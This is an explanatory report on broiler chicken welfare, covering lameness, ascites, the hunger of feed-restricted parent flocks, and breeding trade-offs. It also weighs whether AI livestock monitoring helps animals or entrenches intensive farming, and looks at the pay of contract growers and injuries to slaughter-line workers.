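The best-known survey of the results, *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), scored the walking of about 51,000 British birds near slaughter age. It found that 27.6% walked poorly, including 3.3% that could hardly walk at all. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) reports two later surveys of commercial flocks. One found moderate to severe problems in 24.6% of 5,900 birds in 2017, and the other in about 19%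 of 7,500 birds in 2019. The surveys differed in the birds' ages and in how observers scored them, so these figures do not establish a trend. Companies mostly keep their own figures confidential, as Muir and colleagues point out, so outsiders do not know the current rate.

Infection, poor feed, wet litter and bad lighting also contribute. Lisiecka and colleagues think growth causes damage when the body gains weight faster than bones and tendons can adapt.

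Fast growth can overload the heart in a similar way. More muscle needs more oxygen, so the heart pumps more blood, but the vessels of the lungs may be too narrow to take it. Pressure builds up, the right side of the heart fails, and fluid collects in the belly, a condition called ascites. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (Kościów, Lisiecka and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) cites measurements showing that the left side of the heart contracted by 22% with each beat in broilers with ascites, 39% in unaffected broilers and 43% in Leghorns, a breed of laying hen. The difference between sick and healthy broilers was much larger than the difference between healthy broilers and Leghorns, and Kościów and colleagues warn against concluding that rapid growth inevitably leads to heart failure.

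### Hungry parents

Broilers die young, but their parents, which carry the same genes for appetite and growth, have to live for 60 weeks or more and stay fit to breed. If they eat freely, they become obese, with heart disease, leg problems and poor fertility, so farmers ration their feed. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 review by the European Food Safety Authority, states that all broiler parents experience some restriction, most severely in the fastest-growing breeds. During rearing, they may get as little as 20% to 25% of what they would choose to eat, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*. Some farms feed them only on alternate days.

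Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, describe the result as chronic hunger. To test how strongly the birds wanted to look for food, the researchers put a platform of wood shavings on the far side of a channel of water. They put no food on the platform because seeing and smelling it might have made the birds hungrier. Birds on a restricted diet still crossed the water and foraged in the shavings.

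The conflict between growth and welfare is much harder to avoid with appetite than with legs. The genes for early and late appetite are nearly the same, so Neeteson and colleagues expect that breeding for parents with smaller appetites would require "very large sacrifices" in the growth of their offspring. Breeders partly avoid this by crossing fast-growing fathers with slower-growing mothers, which can eat closer to their fill. Parents are a small minority of chickens, but a hen produces about 120 chicks a year, so producing 70 billion chickens a year would take nearly 600 million hens.

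### What changed when breeders selected for health

Breeding companies responded to the damage. Aviagen stepped up its selection for sound legs in the mid-1980s, began testing the oxygen in birds' blood in 1991 to find weak hearts, and now rejects every breeding candidate with a leg defect. A 2013 survey of broiler breeders found that welfare traits made up 18% to 33% of the weighting in their breeding goals.

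Kapell, Hill and colleagues, in *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, followed three Aviagen lines from 1986. The share of birds with deformed leg bones fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year and crooked toes became rare, even as the birds kept getting heavier. Nearly all of the researchers worked for Aviagen, and they did not correct the trends for changes in feed and lighting. But Canadian government data, which Neeteson and colleagues also cite, show fewer leg problems and much less ascites in commercial birds too.

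Even so, between 8.6% and 12.9% of the birds in these lines had deformed leg bones at five weeks old in 2007–2010. Aviagen's ban on defective parents is a constraint rather than a weight, but it does not cover the billions of birds descended from them. Only about 5% of the variation in these deformities is heritable, so if 10% of a flock is affected and the breeder rejects every affected bird, the rate in the next generation should fall by about half a percentage point (0.05 × 10).

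Selection has also reduced "wooden breast", a disease that hardens the breast muscle. Kościów and colleagues cite a comparison in which about two years of further breeding reduced it by 18.4% while breast yield rose by about 1%.

Adding health to the index clearly helped, and breeders could have done it sooner. It is less clear how much better the average broiler now walks. Aviagen added gait to its breeding goal only in 2011, so the surveys of 2017 and 2019 would have captured just the first few years of any benefit. Aviagen's own figures show steady improvement in the Ross 308 from 2016 to 2022.

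### Fast and slow breeds side by side

Instead of trying to correct the problems of fast-growing chickens, farmers can raise slower-growing ones. Rayner, Newberry and colleagues (2020), in *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*, compared three breeds on a working farm, with four flocks in each condition and roughly 12,000 to 13,500 chicks per flock.

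| | Slow breed A | Slow breed B | Slow breed B | Fast breed C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned maximum density (kg/m²) | 30 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| Age at slaughter (days) | 49 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| Died or culled | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Clearly lame | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Bales with birds on them, near slaughter | 93% | 91% | 84% | 0% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because the planned density was the same. The fast birds died more than twice as often and were nearly five times as likely to be lame. They also played less, and by the end none climbed on the bales the farm had provided. The death rate for breed A leaves out one flock with unusually high early losses, and including it would raise the rate to 4.0%.

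Other trials found smaller or less consistent differences. Dixon (2020), in *Slow and steady wins the race*, raised 1,600 birds of three fast breeds and one slow breed. The slow breed had low mortality and few culls for lameness, but so did one of the fast breeds. *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type* found that only about 1% of birds of either breed were lame on farms with higher welfare standards, although the slower-growing birds still died less often and played more. Good management can evidently prevent much of the lameness in fast breeds. Neeteson and colleagues make the same point with Dutch data. The welfare scores of conventional and slower-growing flocks overlapped heavily when the researchers counted only the condition of the birds.

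Slower-growing birds also live longer. Breed A spent 40% more days in the barn than breed C to produce a bird of about the same weight. If life in the barn is good on balance, the extra days are a benefit, but if it is bad even for a healthy bird, they offset some of the gain from better health.

### Why crowding pays

Farmers rarely earn more by harming an individual bird, but they can earn more by adding birds to a barn, even when crowding leaves every bird slightly worse off. Suppose a barn holds 20,000 birds, and each sells for 30p more than the chick and its feed cost. The farmer makes £6,000 over those costs, pays £4,000 for the building, heating and labour, and keeps £2,000. If she adds 2,000 birds, crowding kills a few more and slows the others' growth, so the average margin drops to 28.5p a bird. She now makes £6,270 over chick and feed costs and still pays £4,000 for the rest, so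 her profit rises by 13.5% to £2,270.

She makes 5% less on each bird than before, but she has 10% more birds and the building costs the same. Adding the birds would raise her profit as long as the margin per bird stayed above about 27.3p. The margin reflects a bird's pain only if that pain reduces the meat she can sell.

Rayner and colleagues confirm that higher densities usually bring better returns per barn, and they cite a general trend towards poorer walking and more foot sores as density rises. But in their own trial, stocking 14% more birds of breed B made no clear difference to deaths or lameness, and breed mattered much more than density within that range. Lisiecka and colleagues add that more room may not help birds' legs if the litter is wet or the ventilation poor.

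Fast growth and crowding both raise the income from a barn by spreading its fixed costs over more meat. If cleaning takes a week between flocks, a barn can raise about 8.7 flocks a year of birds that are ready at 35 days, but only 6.5 of birds that need 49. A farmer who switched to the slower breed would get a quarter less output from the same building and would also have to pay for extra feed.

### Cheap food and less land

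Defenders of the modern broiler argue that it feeds more people at a lower cost. Between 1960 and 2004, American poultry prices rose half as fast as other prices, which matters most to poor households. Breeding also saves land and reduces pollution. Neeteson and colleagues estimate that slow-growing breeds have a 30% to 40% higher environmental impact than conventional ones. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a bird taking 56 days to reach 2.2 kg would need 27% more feed energy than a current broiler.

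These savings are real, but they are per kilogram. The average American ate 9.4 kg of chicken in 1950 and 39.2 kg in 2005. Even if each kilogram took a third less feed, total feed per person would have nearly tripled. Some of that chicken replaced beef, which usually needs more land, so the net effect on land may still be good. The replacement is worse for animals, because it takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one steer.

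People could also offset the extra feed that slower-growing birds need by eating about 21% less chicken, since 1/1.27 is 0.79. Whether that is reasonable to ask depends partly on who would have to cut back, and a price rise would affect poor families first.

Efficiency is also a weaker justification for further harm to the birds than it was for past breeding, because the remaining gains are much smaller. The same study of energy limits estimates that pushing growth to its biological maximum would bring slaughter forward by only 1.2 days and save 8% of the feed.

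### Is it an injustice?

Lameness and hunger are bad for a chicken. They amount to an injustice only if people owe it to the chicken to prevent them.

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Justice for Animals* (2023) that every sentient animal has its own way of life and tries to do the things that matter to it, and that people treat it unjustly when they wrongfully block those efforts, whether on purpose or through negligence. On her view, a bird can be treated unjustly without being in pain, so it also matters that the fast-growing birds in Rayner's trial hardly played and stopped climbing on bales.

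In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka base the claim on history instead. They argue that people brought domesticated animals into human society and bred them to depend on it, and therefore owe them membership, much as a country owes citizenship to the people it has made part of itself. The broiler's parents are an extreme case, because people have bred them so that they cannot eat freely and stay healthy. Slower-growing breeds would not satisfy Donaldson and Kymlicka, who reject killing these animals for food at all.

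Contractualists deny that justice extends so far. They hold that its rules are those people would agree to under fair conditions, and chickens cannot make or keep agreements. Peter Carruthers concludes in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that animals have no moral standing of their own, and that cruelty to them is wrong mainly because it shows bad character. A breeder who selects for growth to sell affordable food need not be cruel, so this theory gives little reason to object to the practice.

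The usual reply is that babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot make agreements either. Carruthers answers that no sharp line separates them from other people, so a society that excluded them would be dangerous and unstable. That may justify protecting them, but it seems to give the wrong reason, because neglecting a baby mainly wrongs the baby. If so, a being can have claims on others without being able to make agreements, and the contractualist needs a different reason to exclude the chicken.

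In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls thought that people probably do not owe animals strict justice, but that cruelty to them is wrong and that their capacity for pleasure and pain gives people duties of compassion. Someone who agrees with Rawls can condemn much of what happened to broilers without calling it unjust. For example, it is hard to reconcile compassion with letting the birds' legs deteriorate when slightly slower growth would have prevented it.

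The two positions differ more when the remedy is expensive. Compassion is easily treated as one consideration to weigh against cheap food, which might outweigh the parent flock's hunger. A claim of justice works more like a constraint, so saving money would not by itself justify keeping a bird hungry.

A crowded chicken would have been better off in an emptier barn, but a chicken with the genes of a slower-growing breed would have been a different bird. It is therefore hard to say that breeding for yield made any particular chicken worse off. Nozick's example of a couple who have a child in order to kill it suggests that this does not excuse the breeder. Someone who knowingly creates an animal that will be lame or hungry is responsible for its condition, even if the only alternative was to create a different animal.

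If chickens have claims of justice, responsibility for the harm is spread as widely as in Young's story of Sandy. Farmers buy the chicks on offer, breeders supply what sells, and shoppers know almost nothing about chicken genetics. But the breeding companies have measured the harm for decades and shown that they can reduce it, so in McKeown's terms the injustice would be avoidable. It would also be entrenched, because breeding changes accumulate over generations, and McKenna describes an industry whose slaughter lines and feed deliveries depend on every bird growing to the same size at the same rate.

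Producers can nevertheless switch breeds, since the large genetics companies already sell slower-growing birds. *Norway Bans Frankenchickens*, in the advocacy newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), reports that Norway will phase out fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027. Norway raises about 70 million chickens a year, or one in every thousand worldwide.

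## Will AI monitoring help farm animals or extend intensive farming?

*Precision livestock farming* uses sensors and software to monitor and manage farm animals automatically. It can change how a farm treats an animal within minutes, whereas breeders take years to change the animal itself. Supporters expect it to catch illnesses and injuries that farmers miss. Critics expect it to make crowded farms cheaper to run, which would put more animals in them and keep the farms in business longer. Monitoring could help each monitored animal and still be bad for animals overall if it leads farmers to keep many more of them.

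### What farms measure

Farmers can put sensors on an animal, inside it or elsewhere in the barn. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) gives examples such as motion sensors, capsules that measure the acidity of a cow's stomach, cameras and microphones. Software analyses the readings and may then act directly, by increasing the ventilation or letting a cow into a milking robot, or alert the farmer that a cow is ready for insemination or may be ill.

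The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) is introducing AI monitoring on all 46 farms that supply its own-brand milk, according to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026). Cameras already in the dairy parlours film the cows, and software tracks each cow's body condition and how she walks, lies, eats and socialises to produce a "cow comfort score". During trials, farmers changed the bedding for some cows, adjusted feeding times so that cows spent less time standing, and altered the design of some stalls. M&S has not disclosed whether farmers will have to pay for the system.

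The egg producer Noble Foods is running a two-year trial of microphones in hen houses, on a free-range farm and at one of its indoor barns. Software looks for changes in the hens' calls that might give early warning of a problem. Nobody knows yet whether this works under normal farm conditions (FarmingUK, *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens*, 2026).

Much larger farms use such systems too. *AI Could Make Animal Exploitation Even Harder to End* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) reports that Muyuan, China's largest pork producer, keeps more than 3 million pigs in 30 buildings, where AI-powered robots monitor their health. The robots' maker calls them "senior veterinarians", but an advocate who saw the system said it tracked health, not welfare, according to Species Unite's *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare at China’s biggest pork producer*.

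These examples do not show how common welfare monitoring is on ordinary farms. In the past, farmers have mostly bought products that raise output. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Italian farms, which found that 48.6% had automatic detection of cows in heat but only 0.2% had automatic monitoring for walking problems. A cow in heat can conceive, so a farmer who misses it delays her next calf and the milk that comes with it. By 2016, companies were selling at least 11 motion-sensor systems for detecting heat and only two for lameness.

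### Does it catch illness sooner?

On a farm with thousands of animals, nobody can watch each of them all day. In *The dangers of AI farming*, Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch set out the optimists' case for AI monitoring before criticising it. Constant monitoring could reveal disease earlier, spare cattle the stress of having people take their temperature, and let cows graze with location trackers instead of being tethered. Farmers would have a reason to pay for it, because sick and dead animals cost them money.

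Frequent checks help even if each check is no more accurate than a person's. If a welfare assessor visits a farm every 90 days, lameness that starts at a random time goes unseen for an average of 45 days, unless the farmer notices it first. M&S says its algorithm performed as well as a trained assessor in tests. An equally accurate camera that filmed the cows every day could find most cases within a few days.

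Such accuracy is unproven for most products. Tuyttens and colleagues report that only 14% of the products on sale for assessing dairy cows' welfare had been externally validated, meaning tested on animals other than those used to develop them. Only 23% of publications on precision pig farming included proper validation. Sensors that detect when cows are in heat have done better, matching or beating human observers. These figures date from 2022 or earlier, and an untested product may still work. But software often does well on the data its developers used and badly elsewhere. Tuyttens and colleagues describe a student project that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in nearly all the wolf pictures. A lameness detector could similarly rely on an irrelevant feature of one farm's floor.

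The equipment can also harm animals. One tracking tag for chickens changed the birds' behaviour and eventually injured them. A redesign solved these problems, but then red mites colonised the tags and the birds needed frequent treatment.

Even an accurate system may measure too little of an animal's welfare. A camera can record weight and gait far more easily than boredom or fear. *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (Payne, 2026) says that some newer technology can detect pain, but a hen in a cage may suffer mainly from having nothing to do. Software may also treat the average animal as healthy and flag only those that differ from it. A system trained on fast-growing chickens like those in Rayner's trial, which stopped climbing on bales, would treat their inactivity as normal.

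Tuyttens and colleagues warn that AI monitoring could change what people mean by welfare. If welfare comes to mean physical health, which farmers already tend to emphasise, then close confinement with constant supervision will look better than it should, and an outdoor system that gives animals more freedom will look worse.

### When is an alarm worth answering?

A farmer who buys a monitoring system still has to decide how likely a problem must be before she acts. Suppose acting costs C whether or not anything is wrong, and saves S if something is. If the probability of a real problem is p, acting pays on average when pS is greater than C, or

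p > C/S.

If checking a flock for avian flu costs 500 and catching an outbreak early saves 100,000, checking pays whenever the chance of an outbreak is above 0.5%. If treating a bird for lameness costs 1 and saves meat worth 2, treatment pays only when the bird is more than 50% likely to be lame. A farmer who maximises profit would therefore set the same system to respond to a 1% chance of flu but ignore a bird that was 40% likely to be lame and in pain.

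The effect on a whole barn can be large. Suppose 1,000 of its 20,000 birds are lame, and the farmer can choose between two settings. The sensitive setting flags 90% of the lame birds and 10% of the healthy ones. The strict setting flags 30% of the lame birds and 0.5% of the healthy ones.

| Setting | Lame birds flagged | Healthy birds flagged | Cost of treatment | Saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
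| Sensitive | 900 | 1,900 | 2,800 | 1,800 | −1,000 |
| Strict | 300 | 95 | 395 | 600 | +205 |

The farmer chooses the strict setting, so 600 lame birds that the system could have found get no treatment. If someone paid her 3 for each lame bird she treated, the same system would earn her 1,700 on the sensitive setting and 1,105 on the strict one, so she would choose the sensitive setting.

Vigilance about flu is good for the birds too, since an outbreak can kill a whole flock. But a company can use a monitoring system to hide neglect. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch imagine an egg producer that finds it unprofitable to treat hens for fractures of the keel, the large bone in the breast. The producer truthfully tells the public that a state-of-the-art system checks for these fractures, but doesn't mention that it has turned the sensitivity down and treats only the worst cases.

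Monitoring can also work against such a company. If its system has recorded thousands of lame birds, the company can no longer claim that it didn't know about them. Tuyttens and colleagues suggest that some farmers may avoid welfare monitoring because they fear the data would invite inspections. The records help animals only if someone outside the company can see them, which is why Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch want the law or a code of practice to make companies publish the records.

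### Which farms gain most?

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch expect farms with the worst housing to benefit most from AI monitoring. Some farms keep chickens in cages stacked four tiers high, and workers have to climb to the top to find sick and dead birds while breathing air full of ammonia. The work is slow and can be dangerous, so automating it saves more money there than in an open barn or on a free-range farm. Manufacturers of stacked cages already advertise "high-tech poultry cages" with automatic monitoring and feeding.

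Even if monitoring helps the birds in every system, the average chicken can end up worse off if cages gain a cost advantage and more birds are kept in them. Suppose each caged bird suffers 10 units of harm and each barn bird 5, and 40% of birds live in cages. The average is 7. Monitoring then cuts the harm to 9 in cages and 4.9 in barns. If 40% of birds remain in cages, the average falls to 6.5, but if the share rises to 60%, the average climbs to 7.4. Birds are better off on average only if the share in cages stays below about 51%.

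Cages might not gain that much. M&S and Noble Foods chose dairy farms and cage-free hens, and monitoring might also help free-range farmers look after birds spread over several fields. Laws and retailers' standards also restrict cages in some markets. The prediction is most plausible in countries with weak welfare laws, where producers compete mainly on price.

AI ethics had paid little attention to animals when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer and his colleague Yip Fai Tse argued in *AI ethics* (2022) that the field should include them. In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, they focus on intensive farming and predict that monitoring will lead to more crowding. Disease limits how many animals a farmer can safely keep together, and software that detects it early raises that limit. Several AI companies openly advertise that their customers can fit more animals into the same space. In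 the invented barn from the start of this report, better ventilation also allowed more crowding unless a legal cap limited the number of birds.

Singer and Tse compare AI with antibiotics and related drugs. Farmers first used these drugs to cure infections in animals, then to prevent infections, and found that the animals also grew faster. In 1948 the drug company Merck obtained an American licence to add one such drug to poultry feed. With less disease, farmers could keep much larger flocks and herds, often in dirty and crowded conditions. Singer and Tse conclude that the drugs did animals far more harm than good.

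The comparison with antibiotics shows that a health technology can make farming more intensive, but AI may add less than antibiotics did. Antibiotics removed a severe limit on crowding, and modern farms already have vaccines, drugs and controlled ventilation. Monitoring would probably make the most difference where disease still kills many animals. Singer and Tse point to China's fish farms, where death rates are high and the best workers' skills are hard to pass on. Software could learn those skills and spread them to every farm without changing the common practice of cutting and skinning fish alive.

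Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch do not object to the technology itself. They imagine an animal sanctuary where cameras watch for bullying and illness and software measures out each animal's medicine. Some sensors, such as rectal ones, might be too intrusive, but most of the monitoring seems harmless because the sanctuary has no commercial goal that competes with the animals' welfare.

### Cheaper meat and more animals

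Monitoring may also increase the number of animals by lowering prices. If harm per animal falls by 5% and numbers rise by 8%, total harm changes by a factor of

0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026,

a rise of 2.6%. The 5% improvement is cancelled out once numbers have risen by about 5.3%. (All of this assumes that the animals' lives are bad enough for an extra life to count as a harm.)

How many more animals are farmed depends on how shoppers respond to price. *The Impact of Food Prices on Consumption* (Andreyeva, Long and Brownell, 2010) reviewed 160 studies of American demand. On average, the studies implied that a 10% price cut would raise purchases of poultry by 6.8%, pork by 7.2%, beef by 7.5% and eggs by only 2.7%. At those rates, extra consumption would cancel a 5% improvement in welfare if the price of chicken fell by 7.7%, or the price of eggs by almost 20%.

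The cost of raising chickens is only part of the shop price. If it is half, a monitoring system would have to cut that cost by about 15% to lower the price by 7.7%. A system that cut it by 4% would lower the price by 2% and raise consumption by 1.4%, so it would have to reduce harm per bird by about 1.3% to leave total harm unchanged.

The volume effect is therefore a strong objection to products that cut costs but do little for welfare, as is true of most products farmers have bought so far. It is a weaker objection to products that make a real difference to the animals. Monitoring can also reduce the number of animals needed to produce the same amount of meat. If deaths in a barn fall from 6% to 4%, the farmer needs about 2% fewer chicks. However, the demand estimates come from a rich country, and poorer people probably respond more strongly to a price cut. The number of animals would rise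 further if monitoring made chicken cheaper relative to beef, because a chicken supplies much less meat than a steer.

### How farms become hard to replace

Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, worry that precision farming could magnify the harms of industrial farming and *lock them in*, making them very hard to change. They classify most of these harms as intentional, legal and widely accepted, so ordinary safeguards against misuse would not prevent them.

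One reason for lock-in is the cost of buildings. Suppose pork from a new high-rise farm costs 2.00 per kilogram to produce, of which 0.50 pays for the building and equipment and 1.50 for feed, energy and labour. If a plant-based product that shoppers like equally well already sells for 1.90, nobody will build the farm. But once the farm exists, the owner cannot recover the 0.50, so she will keep producing as long as pork sells for more than 1.50. To displace the farm, the competitor must now sell for less than 1.50, or less than 1.40 if monitoring saves the farm another 0.10. This protection lasts only until the building wears out and the owner must decide whether to build again.

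Chinese producers have already made investments of this kind. *Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026) describes a pair of 26-storey buildings in Ezhou that hold around 650,000 pigs at a time. The pigs eat from more than 30,000 automatic feeding points, and lifts carry them between floors, forty at a time. A company that has paid for such buildings has a strong financial reason to oppose any law that would empty them.

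Tuyttens and colleagues fear that farmers who rely on sensors will spend less time with their animals and lose the ability to judge an animal's condition by looking at it. If that happened, a farm that wanted to return to less automation would have to find people who still had that skill.

Farming has changed quickly before, however. In a discussion of *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture*, one participant argues that high capital costs and nearly identical products keep the same companies dominant. Another answers that the shift to factory farming was one of the fastest upheavals imaginable, and that today's system looks nothing like that of 75 years ago. The first agrees but says the industry has been much harder to disrupt since it industrialised. The history supports this, though it is a single case. Cheaper production drove the earlier change,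 and a cheaper substitute for meat might drive another.

### A dispute over charity money

Animal advocates disagree about whether charities should help develop this technology. The amounts at stake are growing because some people who have become rich from shares in AI companies care about farmed animals. Beyond Cage Free's open letter *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026) quotes Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter on farm animal welfare, as reporting that such donors had given tens of millions by August 2026. The letter asks them to fund a move to plant-based food. The EA Animal Welfare Fund plans to distribute more than $20 million a year, up from roughly $6 million in 2025.

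*Factory Farming 2.0* attacks the charities that want to spend this money on improving farms. Its main example is Frontier Husbandry, a non-profit that was hiring staff to run a commercial chicken farm. The charity would buy chicks, raise them for six weeks and send them to slaughter, while donors paid for experiments too risky for an ordinary producer. Collectively Gary sees this as a subsidy to the industry and proposes judging each project by a "durability test", based on whether it makes industries that exploit animals "more durable or less durable", regardless of whether it reduces suffering within them.

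The Australian campaigner Sam Tucker-Davis founded Collectively Gary and also signed the open letter, so the two are not independent. He had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake* (Tucker-Davis, 2025), where he calls the danger an "optimization trap", in which improvements to factory farming entrench it. When critics suggested that farms might one day give animals lives worth living, he answered that factory farming is defined by its goal of maximising output at the lowest cost. He wants advocates to oppose the technology in public while pressing for regulation to limit the damage.

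In 2025 the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity on the other side of the dispute, used the phrase "Factory Farming 2.0" to warn about highly automated shrimp farms. Its co-founder Aaron Boddy says it "seems unavoidable" that AI will make farming more intensive. But he thinks the same technology could monitor shrimps individually and improve their lives, if advocates get involved in the right way.

A rough calculation shows how their disagreement depends on how long they expect intensive farming to last. Suppose a technology cuts the annual harm from intensive farming by 5%, and intensive farming would otherwise end in 40 years. Over that time the technology prevents the equivalent of two years of harm (0.05 × 40). If it also delays the end by more than about 2.1 years, it does more harm than good. If the end is only ten years away, a delay of just over six months is enough. If intensive farming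 is never going to end, the technology can't prolong it, so the 5% reduction is all benefit. People who expect to abolish factory farming soon should therefore worry much more about the technology prolonging it than people who think it will last for centuries.

The durability test measures only the delay. Applied strictly, it would reject a vaccine against a painful disease if healthier birds made farms more profitable, however much suffering the vaccine prevented. The argument of the test's opponents also has a gap, because if the industry will adopt AI whatever charities do, it does not need their money for products that pay for themselves. Muyuan and M&S found the technology commercially attractive. A donation does most good when it pays for something producers would not buy, such as a detector for lameness or fear, or independent validation of products already on sale. Running a chicken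 farm to test profitable equipment is harder to defend, unless the charity can show that doing so changes which equipment producers choose.

### Could AI make intensive farming obsolete?

AI might also help to replace farmed animals. Singer and Tse mention NotCo, which uses machine learning to find combinations of plants that taste like animal products, and a company that uses AI to model the production of *cultivated meat*, which is grown from animal cells without raising an animal. If such products became cheaper and better than meat from farmed animals, intensive farming could end without a change in the law or in people's moral views.

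*AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* estimates a 32% chance that AI will make them obsolete, assuming that it transforms the economy and that humans as we know them still exist. The essay gives cultivated meat an 80% chance of becoming workable and, if it does, a 40% chance that it or another method without living animals will supply most meat. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had put the second figure at 70%, which would raise the overall chance to 56%. These figures are guesses.

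The main reason is that the same advances would make ordinary meat cheaper. Robots could build and run farms as well as bioreactors, and a better understanding of biology would help animal breeders as well as cell growers. Cultivated meat should have an advantage because an animal uses some of its feed to grow bones and move around. Cattle waste much more feed this way than shrimp, which need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth. Cultivated beef might therefore undercut ordinary beef while cultivated shrimp never became competitive. If both kinds of meat cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes, shoppers would buy whichever they preferred. The essay cites a figure suggesting that only 13% of consumers would choose cultivated meat today.

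One reader replied that producers might make the choice instead, because cultivated meat would free them from disease outbreaks and slaughterhouses. AI monitoring weakens this argument, since a farm that can prevent outbreaks has less reason to give up animals. Others, who work on AI safety, thought the essay assumed too ordinary a future. Many of them expect advanced AI to change civilisation so completely that biological humans, and their taste for meat, will no longer matter much. Another participant said people outside animal advocacy were nearly certain that such AI would end factory farming, and admitted that advocates might be biased towards thinking their work is still important.

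Bollard told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the end of factory farming is "far from inevitable". The number of animals on factory farms is growing by about 2% a year, a rate that would double it in 35 years. He expects advanced AI to bring better substitutes for meat and more humane technology, but over the past century new technology has mostly made factory farming more efficient and increased the number of animals in it.

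*AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* is more hopeful about making the farms humane. If AI made people much richer, they would hardly notice the cost of treating animals well. However, farms already leave many cheap improvements undone. In the lame birds example, an extra 3 per bird was enough for the farmer to choose the sensitive alarm, but the market did not pay it.

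## What does optimised farming cost workers and small farmers?

Most American chicken companies own the birds and run the feed mill and the slaughter plant, while contract growers borrow money to build their own barns and raise each flock for a fee. Growers' fees and plant wages both add to the cost of a pound of chicken, so a company that minimises this cost has a reason to pay growers less and to get more work out of each employee.

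### How a chicken grower gets paid

Companies usually pay growers through a *tournament*. The company takes the growers whose flocks went to slaughter at about the same time and works out what each flock cost it per pound of chicken, mainly in chicks and feed. Growers with below-average costs get a bonus, and growers with above-average costs get a deduction. In a simple version,

pay = Q × [b + (c̄ − c)],

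where Q is the weight of the flock in pounds, b is the base pay per pound, c is the flock's cost per pound and c̄ is the average cost for the group.

Suppose base pay is 6 cents a pound and a grower's costs are 2 cents a pound above average. She gets 4 cents a pound, so she earns $8,000 on a 200,000-pound flock instead of $12,000. If loan repayments and electricity cost her $9,000 per flock, she ends up $1,000 short. With an average result, she would have had $3,000 left.

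Growers cannot all gain by becoming more efficient. If 20 growers with flocks of this size each cut costs by a cent a pound, the average cost also falls by a cent and nobody's pay changes. The company saves $40,000 and keeps all of it unless it raises the base pay.

The grower also does not control many of the costs that determine her rank. The company chooses the chicks, the feed, the number of birds and the day it collects them. If weak chicks from the company caused 1.5 of the 2 cents, they accounted for $3,000 of her $4,000 loss. Such bad luck should even out over many flocks, unless the company regularly sends its best chicks to the same growers, but a grower with debts may go out of business before it does.

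Companies defend tournaments as performance pay that rewards growers for wasting less feed and so keeps chicken cheap. Tournaments also protect growers from shared misfortunes. If a heatwave raises everyone's costs by 2 cents, the average rises too and nobody loses pay. A contract with a fixed cost target would penalise them all. Each grower still bears the risks that affect only her flock, including those the company creates.

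A disclosure rule that took effect in February 2024 made companies tell growers more about the chicks and other inputs they receive. This can show a grower why she ranked badly, but it doesn't restore her pay. In January 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published a stronger rule, which would ban deductions based on rank and limit how much of growers' pay could depend on rank. Companies would also have to compare growers fairly and disclose certain information before asking them to invest in their barns. Under this rule, the grower in the example would get her full $12,000, though a company might respond by lowering base pay and paying larger bonuses.

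The USDA has delayed the start of the stronger rule from July 2026 to the end of 2027 while it decides what to do with it, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The department had estimated significant costs for companies and growers, and no benefits that it could quantify. Supporters replied that growers would benefit from more certain income, which would help them plan and manage their debts. The department's cost-benefit total leaves out these gains because nobody has quantified them.

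Both sides claim to speak for growers. According to The Fence Post's *APHIS delays poultry rule until 2027*, the National Chicken Council praised the government for listening to chicken farmers who oppose the rule. But about 2,700 of the more than 2,800 public comments opposed the delay, and only about a dozen supported it. Neither the council's statement nor the comment count is a reliable measure of growers' opinions, since the council represents the companies and about 2,600 of the comments were form letters. One commenter warned that a proper survey would be nearly impossible because growers fear retaliation from the companies.

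There is also little evidence on incentives. The USDA says that existing research does not address how hard growers would work if companies stopped making deductions. Some growers' contracts could help to answer this, because a court settlement in a case against the meat company Cargill ended reductions in their base pay and limited their performance pay. If costs did not rise under those contracts, the companies' defence would look much weaker.

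### Faster lines and sore hands

A faster line at a poultry slaughter plant lowers the cost of processing each bird. It could also injure more workers, who make the same forceful movements thousands of times a shift. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the USDA that inspects slaughter plants, paid researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, to investigate. In January 2025 they published Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues' *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study (PULSE)* and the matching *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*.

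The researchers filmed workers and measured their muscle activity. They gave each worker a score that combined the force and pace of their hand movements. A score above 1 counted as high risk because it is associated with at least double the usual risk of carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful condition in which a nerve is squeezed at the wrist.

| | Poultry | Pork |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 11 | 6 |
| Workers | 1,047 | 574 |
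| Line speeds | 140 to 175 birds a minute | 1,106 pigs an hour, and up to 300 more |
| Workers at high risk | 81% | 46% |
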